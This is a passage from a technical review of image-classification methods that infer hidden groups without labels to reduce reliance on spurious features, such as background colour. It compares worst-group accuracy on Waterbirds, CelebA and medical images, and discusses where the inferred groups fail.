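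CIFAR-10 has no group labels, but people can at least inspect which images XRM's twins classified correctly and which they misclassified. The correctly classified planes were mostly in blue skies and the deer mostly on green land, while the misclassified ones were less typical. A person can see from these images that background colour may be a misleading cue.

### Distances, clusters and specialists

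Newer methods infer groups differently. *Let Samples Speak* takes a trained standard network and computes the average internal representation of each class. It treats an image as a minority example if the image lies closer to another class's average than to its own class's. It then learns a simple transformation that pulls both groups of a class towards the midpoint between them, and retrains the classifier on the result.

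The paper proves that this split is exact in a simplified model, in which the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature has strength B, and the two agree in a share ρ of the data. The condition is

B²(2ρ − 1) > 1

This is the same inequality that Fazla and Hashemi derived as the condition for the spurious feature to be learned first, with B² in place of their β^s and a core strength of 1. Measuring distances avoids choosing a stopping point, but it works under the same condition as using early mistakes. In this model, if the spurious feature is too weak, no image crosses to the wrong class, and the method doesn't split the data.

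That should make it safer when the core feature is the stronger one, and one result supports this. When gender was made the label in CelebA and hair colour the spurious feature, reversing their usual roles, worst-group accuracy still rose slightly, from 90.6% to 92.4%, but average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%.

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) train a classifier and then split each class into an "easy" part, which it got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. They give each part its own output in the network and continue training, and can repeat the split. The output that responds most strongly to a new image determines both its class and whether it counts as easy or hard. They choose settings by the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups, which they report closely tracks true worst-group accuracy.

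On Waterbirds, the hard landbird output captured 82% of landbirds on water, while the easy one kept 92% of landbirds on land. Landbirds on land are so common that they could still make up most of the hard part. At those rates, the hard part of the training set would contain about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 landbirds on land.

The next table compares methods that use no group labels for training or tuning, except for the last two rows, which use them and are included for comparison. ExMap clusters heatmaps of the image regions that a network relied on. Garg and colleagues quote its results. MARLA is Gourabathina and colleagues' method from an earlier section.

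| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4% | 54.3% |
| EIIL | 64.5% | 41.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| BAM | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| Garg and colleagues | 88.0% | 86.1% |
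| Just Train Twice, tuned with group labels | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The three older methods barely help without group labels, and on CelebA they did worse than standard training. Most of the newer methods match or beat what Just Train Twice achieved with labels, and the best come close to group DRO. These differences are too large to attribute to variation between runs.

But the task is easier on Waterbirds than elsewhere, because *Let Samples Speak* learns its transformation on the validation images, and their balance helps even without labels. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, so the CelebA column is the better guide.

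Both datasets also have a spurious feature that networks learn easily. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if the features of the minority examples are also easy to learn. On a set of handwritten digits where the difficulty was a rare digit rather than a misleading cue, their method's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, about the same as standard training's 93.9%.

### Deciding what the groups mean

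Another problem is that nothing identifies what the members of an inferred group have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that groups found without labels in medical images may make no clinical sense, or may have little to do with what makes a model more robust. It proposes tying them to interpretable properties so that people can check the groups.

Delzer and Bender tried to obtain group labels with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps much as ExMap does. On artificial pictures of a square against a bright or dark background, the labels were almost perfect. On portraits labelled by whether the person smiles, with the opacity of a watermark as the spurious feature, SpRAy placed 30 images in one minority group, and only 20% of them belonged there. On portraits labelled by hair colour, it produced no usable labels. The images often clustered by background colour instead of by gender.

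Correcting a model with the wrong groups could make it worse than leaving it uncorrected. A standard network detecting breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals had a worst-group accuracy of 42.1%. Group DRO raised this to 75.6% with the true groups but lowered it to 38.6% with the groups from SpRAy.

These datasets were much smaller than the usual benchmarks, with only eight training images in most minority groups. The study also didn't include XRM or the other recent methods in the table above, so the failures don't carry over directly to those methods. But Delzer and Bender's account is relevant to anyone who infers groups. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so they drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the data, after trying many settings. They knew which spurious feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge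 could have found the same groups.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that worked best in their study, uses no group labels but still relies on human judgement. It edits an image until the model changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the object belongs to the new class. If only the watermark has changed, the teacher rejects the new class, and the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This gave the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. In the experiments, however, the teacher was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the spurious correlation.
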